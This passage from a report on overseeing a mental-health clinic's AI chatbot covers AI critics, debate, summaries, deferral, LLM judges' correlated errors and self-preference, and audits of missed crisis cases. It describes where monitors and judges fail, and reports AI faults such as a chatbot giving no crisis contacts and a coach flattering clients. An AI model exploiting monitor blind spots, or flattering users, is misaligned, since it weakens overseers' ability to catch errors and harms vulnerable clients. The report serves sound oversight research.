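In the clinic, an alert already shows the reviewer that the software has flagged a possible problem. The screen can still hide the AI's severity rating and summary for the few seconds it takes the reviewer to read the passage and choose a severity tier. The higher of the two ratings could then set the deadline, so that a reviewer can't lower the urgency by mistake before seeing why the AI's rating differed. In a red alert, the countdown should start immediately, based on the AI's rating, even while that rating is hidden.

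Reviewers can be fully independent only in the random sample, if the software mixes flagged and unflagged conversations and hides which are which. Reviewing conversations without seeing the flags would also keep them in practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 Polish endoscopists. In examinations done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared two short periods with no control group, so other changes could explain the fall. But reading a few conversations a week without help takes little time.

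### Limiting time at the screen

Many workplaces limit how long people do monitoring work without a break, and a limit is plausible here too. The Australian doctors described more alert fatigue late at night and towards the end of a shift, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. This evidence doesn't establish whether a reviewer should stop after 30 minutes or two hours. In the New York study, the number of reminders per visit affected how many reminders clinicians accepted, but the number of patients they saw did not. A short session with many confusing alerts might therefore be worse than a long one with few.

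The clinic's weekly sample takes about five hours to read. Splitting it into five one-hour sessions would be a reasonable start, but the one-hour length is a guess. The clinic could place test cases at random points in each session to see whether reviewers miss more of them near the end. If they do, it could shorten the sessions.

### Telling reviewers what they missed

A reviewer who closes a real alert as false may never learn of the mistake. If nothing happens to the client, or the client leaves, the decision looks right. The reviewer then concludes from experience that closing alerts quickly is safe.

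Some evidence suggests that seeing errors makes people more careful. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, found that they checked 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, and those who had run into its errors checked more. But people who check more also find more errors, so the survey can't establish which came first. Checking only 70% isn't necessarily careless either, since an experienced clinician may concentrate on the parts where mistakes are likely.

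The effect of feedback may also wear off. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed had become more attentive after making a mistake, but one said that after a while "your brain kind of becomes complacent again". The effect of a single training day on missed cases would probably fade too, so the clinic should give feedback every few weeks, using both test cases and real misses.

If managers discipline reviewers for missed cases, reviewers will protect themselves by marking every doubtful conversation as urgent, and their colleagues will get more false alarms. A better way to discuss a missed case would be to show the transcript at a meeting, let everyone write down what they would have done, and only then reveal what happened to the client.

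## Using AI to help the reviewer check the AI

Feedback can make reviewers more careful, but it doesn't give them more time. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grow Therapy's clients have held 352,649 conversations with its AI coach. Reading them all at the example clinic's rate of three minutes each would take about 17,600 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

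Reviewers can also lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. For example, a client who takes lithium might ask the clinic's AI about a headache, and the AI might suggest ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes dangerously. A psychotherapist without medical training may not know this and so may see nothing wrong with the suggestion.

Scalable oversight is meant to help with both problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, instead uses the term "amplified oversight" for supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors, because "scalable" can also mean handling a large number of outputs. The clinic's problem is mostly the number of outputs, with an occasional difficult case like the ibuprofen one. In both situations, a second AI can turn a long or difficult check into a shorter one that the reviewer can do.

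### A critic that points to possible faults

A critic is a language model that looks for faults in another model's work. At the clinic, it would receive the whole conversation and the client's list of medicines, and would list possible faults, each with an exact quotation from the transcript and a reason. Ordinary software would then discard any fault whose quotation doesn't appear in the transcript, and the reviewer would judge the rest. For the client with the headache, the critic might quote the AI's suggestion, point to lithium on the medicines list and name the interaction. The therapist still couldn't judge the pharmacology, but would know to phone the prescriber.

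McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested the idea on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained AI critics that found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but the critics also invented some. People who worked with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone, with fewer invented ones.

A critic has since helped in working clinics, though it checked clinicians rather than an AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that physicians who rated the cases found 12.7% fewer treatment errors with a tool named AI Consult. Two language models rating the same outcome put the reduction at 19.1% and 21.5%. The physicians' lower figure is safer for planning.

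Critics are much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error. An LLM judge compared each note with the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, which leaves no text in the note to examine, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

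The best remedy was to have the AI list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note, but this still missed most omissions. One version found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

The AI's worst failure in Marek's conversation was also an omission, because it never asked about suicide. A critic given the open question "Is anything wrong with these replies?" might miss that. The clinic could instead give the critic specific questions like those its human reviewers answer, such as "Did the AI check the client's medicines?" This extrapolates from medical notes to chat replies, so the clinic would have to test it.

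### How many faults to show

An AI critic can also propose too many errors for a reviewer to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had an AI search 565 notes by three commercial products for errors. It proposed 13,678, or about 24 per note. At half a minute each, a person would need 114 hours to check them. A filter for importance reduced the list to 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and 618 remained.

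Most of the proposed errors that passed the filtering were real. A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of the 21 they checked, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the physician also checked nine proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be real. The filtering therefore saved a great deal of time but discarded some real errors.

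The number of errors the model confirmed depended heavily on its instructions. On the same sample of proposed errors, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A clinic therefore learns little from "no faults found" unless it knows how strict the instructions were. It can choose the strictness the same way it chooses an alert threshold.

Adding another round of criticism can make the result worse. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate therapists on a 60-item checklist, using transcripts of real sessions. They compared the ratings with those of expert supervisors for 30 sessions. The models generally did best when they extracted evidence before giving a rating. In one set-up, a second AI then criticised the ratings and the first revised them. When the checklist was split into its ten categories,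 this extra step lowered balanced accuracy (where 0.5 is chance) from 0.72 to 0.65 for one model and from 0.61 to 0.57 for another, and left the third at 0.67. The clinic should probably send the critic's first list straight to a person.

There is little evidence on whether a critic makes clinicians themselves more observant. In a small trial of *CARE*, a tool that flags omissions in medical summaries, the share of omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the higher figure appears to include omissions that the tool flagged and the clinicians did not find themselves. The share the clinicians found themselves rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. All three clinicians were also co-authors of the study.

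### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested what an AI assistant should show people who check facts. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and the analysis focused on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence. Participants were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the assistant's search results and quotations from web pages.

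None of the other forms of help gave a significant improvement. When people saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged. Showing only quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. For the clinic, this favours a critic that shows the AI's ibuprofen advice beside the relevant line of the medicine's leaflet, without a label such as "serious error, 90% confidence".

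But when the researchers returned to the same pool of participants, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing the verdict with a confidence score now made people significantly less accurate than having no help. A clinic that tests its critic on new reviewers should therefore test it again after a few months.

Having reviewers do their own research may not protect them either. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people could check an AI's long answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

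### Two models arguing opposite readings

In debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. For the client with the headache, the question could be whether ibuprofen was safe to suggest. One model defends the reply and the other attacks it, each quoting the transcript and a medical source, and then each responds to the other's case. The therapist may be unable to assess the whole subject, but can see that one model has a source for the interaction while the other has only pointed out that ibuprofen is a common painkiller. The method depends on false claims being easier to expose than to defend.

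*BLUEmed* (2026) uses debate to find errors in clinical notes. Two AI experts assess a note, one with evidence from WebMD and the other with evidence from the Mayo Clinic. If they disagree, each responds to the other's argument. A third model then decides from the arguments and evidence, without seeing the note, so that it won't form its own bias. A therapist who uses this method should still have the transcript open, because both debaters could miss the same line.

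Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that short debates failed to help judges in early experiments in 2022, but later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. A reviewer with two minutes for a client's long history is in a similar position to that judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that reading a debate about COVID-19 claims raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3 points.

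Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. After reading a debate, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy barely changed with a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and group discussion after the debate added nothing.

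When language models judged the debates, the results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So the clinic shouldn't assume that a small, cheap model can judge the debates well enough that the reviewer doesn't have to read them.

Recchia and colleagues tested something close to a short debate. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, with help from an older OpenAI model that answered 75% of them correctly. People who talked with the model were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a debate format also did not help.

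In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable AI judges decided debates better, while more capable debaters made little difference. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), that study also found that debate succeeded more often than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen AI grew stronger.

Debate suits questions that evidence can settle. It would suit Marek's alert poorly, because neither debater can know what he has decided. Debate also adds reading time. Carro and colleagues gave each of the two debaters three turns of up to 100 words, so a full debate could take two and a half minutes to read. The clinic needs only three minutes to review a whole conversation, so debate is worth the reading time only for a long history or a point the reviewer can't judge alone.

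### Summaries of summaries

A client who talks with the AI every evening produces hours of text between appointments. A model can condense it in stages, as in the instructions that *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) sets out for long dialogues:

1. Summarise each conversation separately.
2. Merge groups of these summaries, keeping all names, technical terms and facts.
3. Merge the results into one summary under a strict length limit.

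For 14 conversations over three weeks, the clinic would get 14 short summaries, three weekly summaries, and one page for the therapist. Each line on that page should link to the weekly summary, which should link to the conversation.

The same approach can reveal patterns across clients. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that sorts about 4,000 short summaries of AI use into roughly 70 broad themes, which a person can browse. At the clinic, a theme such as "painkillers with lithium" might contain six conversations from six clients. Each therapist would have seen at most one odd reply, but someone reading all six conversations could spot a fault in the AI that the clinic can fix.

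Each merge gives the model another chance to leave something out. If every stage keeps 90% of the important details, three stages keep about 73%. Where a detail appears in the text can also affect whether the model keeps it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which is about long political debates, notes that cutting a text into arbitrary chunks had not stopped models from favouring details in certain places. It divides the debates along their existing structure instead. The clinic could similarly merge by subject, such as sleep, medicines and risk, rather than in groups of five conversations.

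As on the alert screen, the client's exact words about suicide, violence or stopping a medicine should appear on the top page without being summarised. The software can also count nights of poor sleep and similar details directly from the individual summaries, so that "slept badly on 11 of 14 nights" doesn't become "some sleep problems" as summaries are combined.

### Learning to defer

None of these tools selects which conversations a person should review. In research on learning to defer, a system learns when to rely on an AI's judgement and when to hand the case to a human expert. The simplest rule is to defer when the AI's confidence is low.

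Jain and colleagues had an AI judge each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as its confidence. People judged the sentences for which that share was 62% or lower. There were only 280 of these, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
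|---|---|
| People only, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI only | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The combination did better than either alone because people were more accurate where the AI was uncertain. The rule fails when the AI is confident but wrong. An AI that misreads Marek's paperwork as good news might give the same answer in all 50 runs, so the clinic would still need its alerts and would still need to read some conversations at random. Grow Therapy uses a similar mix. According to Scult and colleagues, its clinicians prioritize safety events, read more of the unusually long and low-scoring conversations, and add a random sample.

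A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how busy the reviewers are. If the clinic sent 15% of its 2,000 weekly conversations to a person, those 300 conversations would take 15 hours to read. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with a queue, where the penalty for handing over another case depends on how many are already waiting. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns who is good at which task while keeping each person within a long-term workload limit. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for experts whose accuracy and availability change, for example through fatigue.

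The choice can also be among several experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes the task as finding the most suitable expert for each case without using more resources than necessary. The ibuprofen question should go to the prescriber, even if a therapist is free sooner.

These are mostly mathematical methods, and a small clinic won't have the data to train them. It can still require a stronger reason to send a case to a reviewer when the queue is long.

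### Ranking cases by benefit per minute

A simple score can apply that principle:

priority = chance that review changes the outcome × harm avoided ÷ minutes needed

The chance that a review will change something differs from the chance that something is wrong, because another review may change nothing if the therapist already knows about a problem and has acted on it. Staff can rate harm from 0 to 100, where 100 is a death. Dividing by the minutes a review takes favours cases where a short check can prevent a lot of harm.

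Suppose a reviewer opens three cases at 9 a.m.

| Case | Chance that review changes the outcome | Harm avoided | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI suggested ibuprofen to a client on lithium | 30% | 60 | 10 | 1.80 |
| A client repeats long-standing suicidal thoughts, with no new detail, and the therapist called yesterday | 2% | 100 | 5 | 0.40 |
| The AI recommended long afternoon naps to a client with insomnia | 50% | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

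The score puts the ibuprofen case first, because a phone call to the prescriber may well prevent harm that nobody else has noticed. Sorting by severity alone would put the client with suicidal thoughts first. The ibuprofen case stays on top even if its chance is half as large, but the order of the other two is less certain. If the chance for the suicidal client were 1% instead of 2%, that case's score would fall to 0.20 and it would move to the bottom.

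The score can also rank a serious case far too low. If a client like Marek has a 10% chance that a call changes the outcome, a harm of 100 and 45 minutes of work, his priority is 0.22, below the advice about naps. Red alerts must therefore stay outside the ranking, and no score should extend a response window. The clinic can use the ranking to order alerts with similar deadlines and to choose what to read in the time left over. For routine matters, it could set a cut-off of 0.2 on quiet days and 0.5 on busy ones. The nap advice would then reach a reviewer on a quiet day and otherwise wait for the next appointment.

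The clinic would have to estimate the chance that reviewing a case will lead to a change by counting how often review of similar cases did so in its own records. Those records cover only reviewed cases. If the ranking wrongly puts a type of case last every time, the clinic will never find out, so reviewers should occasionally take a low-scoring case.

### When the assistant has the same blind spots

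All of this relies on an AI to find another AI's mistakes. If both were trained on similar text, the critic may also miss the interaction between lithium and ibuprofen. Its failure to flag the problem would reassure the therapist, which could be worse than having no critic.

Suppose the clinic's AI gives harmful advice in 20 conversations a month, and the critic catches 80% of the errors that staff invent to test it. If the critic did equally well on the AI's real errors, it would miss four a month. But if half of the real errors came from gaps in knowledge that the critic shares, and it caught only 30% of those and 80% of the rest, it would miss nine, and the test with invented errors would not show the difference.

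There is good evidence that models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated what this does to a panel of AI judges. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the panel provides about as much independent information as

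n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The table shows results for smaller and larger panels on two sets of questions about which of two AI replies is better.

| Panel | Worth in independent judges, general set | Majority vote correct, general set | Majority vote correct, safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
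| Three leading models from different companies | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| The six leading and five small models together | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models were highly accurate on the general set, but when one was wrong, the others were often wrong too, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Using a different kind of AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that the language models made nearly all of the same errors that the other grader made confidently.

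AI critics can also narrow what a reviewer considers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 comments on research papers. The AI reviewers competed well with human ones and raised valid points that people had missed, but their comments overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did.

### Models that prefer their own answers

A model may also judge its own work too kindly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eight models each answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. It measured bias by how much higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven models did. Counting how often a model ranked its own answer first would not have shown bias, because that answer may have been the best.

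All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large in simulated doctor-patient consultations, which are closer to the clinic's transcripts. Doctors haven't finished rating the answers, so the study doesn't yet show which judges were right, and the seven other models could share a bias against a good answer.

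The models preferred their own answers even when the names of the models that wrote them were hidden, so hiding names would not solve the problem. Revealing the names slightly reduced the preference. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Models also favoured answers from their own family, although that comparison included their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer models that behave similarly to them, so the problem could extend beyond one company's models.

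### Choosing and testing a critic

The clinic should at least use a critic from a different model family than the AI that talks with its clients. This should reduce self-preference, but it won't remove shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors at least as much as several Gemini models did with each other. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones brought more independent information and made the majority vote more accurate on both sets of questions. On the general set, though, three leading models alone did better still. Fox and colleagues also found the weakness with omissions in both model families they tested.

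Human labels are therefore a better safeguard than a second brand of AI. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. A small random sample would contain few real problems, so the clinic should add real errors from its reviewers' records. Two therapists should label the conversations before they see what the critic found. The clinic can then check which real errors the critic caught and look for subjects, such as medicines, on which both models fail.

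Labels can also correct the critic's totals. Pillai and colleagues used their 30 expert-rated sessions to adjust the models' ratings of 288 unrated ones. As a simplified example, suppose the critic reports a fault in 10% of the clinic's conversations. In a random sample that therapists have also labelled, the critic reports a fault in 12% and the therapists find one in 8%. The critic overcounts by four percentage points, so the best estimate for all conversations is 6%. The labelled sample would have to be large for that estimate to be precise.

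People can also notice patterns that nobody asked the critic to look for. At Grow Therapy, human reviewers found that the coach tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people, agreeing with the client's description of them instead of helping the client explore their own part. A critic trained to be agreeable might well have approved of those replies. When the critic finds nothing, the clinic's screen should list the questions it checked rather than show a green tick, so the reviewer can see what is left to look for.

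## Checking the conversations that raised no alert

Suppose two clinics each get 39 alerts a week, of which 19 are true. One clinic's software misses one client in trouble each week, and the other's misses 19. Their alert records look the same. Reviewers at both clinics can work out that about half of their alerts are true, but not the software's sensitivity, because that also depends on the real cases in conversations nobody reads.

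People have to read some of the unflagged conversations, and the clinic has to choose them so that it can estimate what is in the rest. An AI critic can read every conversation, but it may miss the same ones as the alert software. Waiting for staff to notice missed cases isn't enough either, and Cerebral's count had this weakness.

### How the Ash audit worked

The January 2026 study of Ash by Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom worked for its maker, also included a much larger audit. Ash has two safety layers. The chatbot should give crisis contacts, such as the US 988 lifeline, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis contacts when it detects a risk.

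The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
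| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had caught these too | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read the rest | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Client got no crisis contacts | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed at least 80 conversations with a real risk, but in 77 of them the chatbot had given crisis contacts. The other three involved self-harm. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the chat was ending. Another promised to contact someone, but the chatbot gave no hotline. In the third, the chatbot calmed the user down without mentioning crisis contacts.

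Using one detector to look for another's misses saved the clinicians a great deal of reading, since nearly one in four of the conversations they read was a real case. It also turned up language that a test set would be unlikely to include. One user referred to self-harm, and to how close they were to acting, in a private code of shapes and colours. The code alone didn't trigger the classifier, but the chatbot recognised it and gave crisis contacts.

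This part of the audit can find only cases the judge flags. The blinded sample of 600 conversations described earlier, which the researchers drew at random from the same 20,000, can also reveal cases the judge missed. The judge flagged all six real cases in that sample. But a judge that catches only 54% of real cases, the bottom of the 95% interval, would also flag all six about once in 40 tries (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025).

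### What the audit counted as a miss

The audit measured whether clients got crisis contacts but did not follow what happened to the clients afterwards. A client who ignored the hotline number would count as a success, while one of the three failures was a user who later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away.

At the clinic, an alert is supposed to prompt someone to call the client. If the clinic had relied on this classifier, nobody would have called any of the 80 clients, including the 77 who got a hotline number.

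It is unclear what share of real cases those 80 were, because the clinicians did not read the 456 conversations that both systems flagged. If all 456 were real, the classifier missed about 15% of the cases the judge found. But the random sample suggests that only about 1% of conversations, or 200 of the 20,000, involved a real risk. In that case the classifier missed 80 of 200, or 40%. The sample is too small to show which figure is closer to the true rate.

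The audit's headline failure rate of 0.38% divides the three failures by all 800 flagged conversations, many of which involved no risk. Stamatis and colleagues estimate that there were between 3 and about 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations. The higher number allows for a judge that catches only 54% of cases. This estimate assumes that the chatbot responds equally well in the conversations the judge misses, but it will respond worse in those if it misreads the same kinds of message as the judge. Without that assumption, the random sample shows only that fewer than about 0.5% of conversations ended in failure, or up to about 100 of the 20,000.

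A clinic that copies the method should change the statement in the judge's written instructions that the safety system had not flagged the session. The system had in fact flagged more than half of the sessions that the judge went on to flag. A judge told that another system found nothing may be less likely to flag a session.

### The rule of three

The 0.5% limit comes from the rule of three. If a reader finds no misses in n randomly chosen conversations, the true miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, that is 3/600, or 0.5%.

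The rule comes from asking how high the miss rate could be before a clean sample would be surprising. If a share p of all conversations are misses, the chance that n random ones include none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule gives the earlier limits of 3% after 100 clean conversations and 0.6% after 500.

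The clinic's software leaves 1,961 conversations a week unflagged, and about one of them is a real case. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, reviewers would have to read every unflagged conversation from three weeks, about 5,900 in total, which would take about 294 hours. Reading a single week's conversations isn't enough because one missed case a week is only an average. If misses occur independently, about 37% of weeks will contain none.

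At 100 conversations a week, almost all of them unflagged, the clinic would need more than a year to sample 5,900. The table shows what it could rule out before then if reviewers find no missed cases.

| Random unflagged conversations read, with no miss | Time at 100 a week | Reading hours | Missed cases a week that are still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 week | 5 | 59 |
| 600 | 6 weeks | 30 | 10 |
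| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 50 | 6 |
| 5,900 | 59 weeks | 295 | 1 |

One clean week provides almost no evidence, since the software could still have missed 59 cases, about three times as many as the clinic expects in total. Even after ten clean weeks, it could be missing six clients a week. The weekly sample in Utah's acne pilot has the same limitation, so its usefulness depends on how many prescriptions the physician checks.

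The rule also assumes that readers recognise every missed case they read. If planted test cases show that they catch only 80%, the clinic would need to read about 7,400 conversations instead of 5,900. Twenty conversations from one client are also weaker evidence than 20 from different clients, because the software may handle one person's way of writing consistently well or badly.

Once readers find a miss, 3/n no longer applies. The upper limit becomes about 4.7/n after one miss and 6.3/n after two. If readers found one miss in 1,000 conversations, the clinic could have up to about nine misses a week.

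The rule works for sensitivity too, if n is the number of real cases. To show that the software misses fewer than 5% of them, the clinic would need a sample with about 60 real cases, all of them flagged. At a base rate of 1%, that means reading about 6,000 random conversations.

### Reading where misses are more likely

The clinic doesn't have time for that much random reading, so it should read more heavily where it expects misses, most obviously just below the alert threshold. In September, the judge flagged 318 of the 10,000 Ash conversations in only one or two of its four runs. A similar share at the clinic would be about 64 conversations a week, which would take a little over three hours to read.

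If half of the clinic's missed cases are in this group, reading all 64 conversations each week would give the clinic a 95% chance of finding a missed case within six weeks, after 384 conversations instead of 5,900.

But a detector can also miss conversations that score well below the threshold. Every client at risk in the 318 Ash conversations got crisis contacts. In all three failures, the classifier missed a conversation that the judge had flagged in at least three runs. The clinic should therefore also read conversations on which two detectors disagree. If its alerts come from an LLM judge, the second detector could be a trained classifier or a broad word list.

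The random sample is still necessary because some conversations will look harmless to every detector. Marek's message about his paperwork could be one of them. To estimate its total misses, the clinic has to weight the two groups differently. Reviewers read all of the 64, so each missed case there counts once, but they read only a random sample of 100 from the other 1,897, so each missed case in that sample counts about 19 times. Adding the two counts without weighting them would make the software look much better than it is.

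Clinics that use the same software can pool their results. Ten clinics of this size, each reading 100 random conversations a week, would reach 5,900 in about six weeks. They would need to share only counts, so no transcripts would leave a clinic. The counts can be combined only if the clinics use the same software version and threshold and define a missed case the same way. Each clinic should still look at its own misses, because a good overall result could hide one clinic where the software does badly, for example because most of its clients are teenagers or write in a second language.

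### Working back from bad outcomes

When a client attempts suicide, goes to hospital in a crisis or makes a serious complaint, a reviewer can also read that client's conversations from the previous 30 days to check whether there was a warning sign, whether the software flagged it and whether anyone acted. This focuses the review on the cases that matter most, and it can reveal failures that an audit of crisis contacts would count as successes.

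A reviewer who knows that a client attempted suicide will find warning signs in remarks that would have worried nobody at the time. To limit this hindsight bias, the clinic could mix these transcripts with those of similar clients who had no crisis, and hide which are which. If reviewers mark both groups equally often, the conversations probably contained little the software could have used. The faint signs in the Mayo Clinic messages suggest this will happen fairly often.

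Working back from bad outcomes can't produce a miss rate, because a clinic never hears about some of them and many clients who write similar things come to no harm. It will also be too slow for a clinic that sees only a few crises a year. Checking at appointments is quicker. If a client tells the therapist that they had suicidal thoughts in the past week, the therapist can check whether the client also mentioned them to the AI and whether an alert followed. This takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on any detector, but it misses clients who hide such thoughts from the therapist.

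### How brokerage firms review messages

US brokerage firms have long had a similar problem, because their staff send customers more messages than supervisors can read. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates these firms, has detailed rules for checking those messages.

Under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, each firm needs written procedures for reviewing messages to and from customers. The procedures must identify certain kinds of messages, including complaints, customers' instructions, and messages about customers' money and securities. For messages on other subjects, the firm decides how much to review based on risk. Firms need not read every message, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59*. But a firm that doesn't review all messages before they go out must train its staff in the procedures and check that the staff follow them. When FINRA proposed this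 flexible approach, two commenters objected that it would weaken supervision.

Firms may use word lists to select messages for review. FINRA's guidance makes the supervisor responsible for gaps in the list, according to Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). A supervisor therefore can't excuse a missed message by saying the software didn't select it.

The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. The rule also says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," a sentence the clinic could copy into its own procedures. The clinic would not meet this standard with a log of opened transcripts, but it would come closer with a log that included the reader's name and decision.

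FINRA also bars supervisors from supervising their own work or reporting to the people they supervise. A firm too small to follow this rule must document why and explain how its arrangement still works. The clinic should similarly have someone other than the client's therapist read the random sample, because a therapist who missed a warning sign before an appointment may well miss it again. A clinic with only two therapists could trade samples with another clinic, if its clients have agreed.

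The brokerage rules are stronger on record-keeping than on measurement. Rule 3110 sets no sample size and doesn't require firms to estimate what their word lists miss. A firm could document every review perfectly and still not know how much it was missing, like the two clinics with identical alert records.

#### FINRA on AI chatbots

Since May 2024, FINRA has told firms that its existing communications rules require them to supervise a chatbot's messages to investors. The requirements depend on what the messages are about and how many people receive them.

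FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people regularly check the outputs for errors and bias. The version record is especially useful for sampling because it shows which clean samples came from the model now in use.

In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed loosening the requirement for approval before release. At present, a qualified supervisor must approve most messages that go to more than 25 retail customers in a 30-day period. Under the proposal, each firm would decide which types of message carry enough risk to need this approval. FINRA proposed the change partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Firms would stay responsible for all their messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. They could use AI tools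 to help with the review, provided they vet, test and monitor those tools.

Firms must currently send FINRA certain advertisements that compare investment funds at least ten business days before using them. Part of the proposal would let them file up to ten business days afterwards, although about 13% of the 1,315 filings from 2023 to 2025 did not comply with the rules. FINRA considers that rate relatively low. It would be alarming for medication advice, so the clinic should copy FINRA's record-keeping but set its own tolerance for error.

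FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. For AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human involvement, the regulator suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut them down.

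### When an audit should change the threshold

When a reader finds a missed case, the clinic should first check how the software scored it. If the score was just below the threshold, a lower threshold might help. If the software rated the conversation as harmless, the clinic needs better instructions or another detector, because only an extremely low threshold would catch the case. The clinic should then test the improved version on old conversations to see whether it finds this case and similar ones, and how many false alerts it adds.

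The ratio of 20 false alerts to one missed case can help the clinic decide whether to lower the threshold. Suppose lowering it would send alerts for all 64 conversations just below it. If they contain one real case every two weeks, the clinic would catch an extra 0.5 cases a week, which justifies ten more false alerts, but it would get about 63. The clinic should therefore leave the threshold alone and keep reading that group once a week. If the weekly reading regularly found four real cases among the 64, the clinic should lower the threshold, because up to 80 more false alerts would be acceptable and it would get 60.

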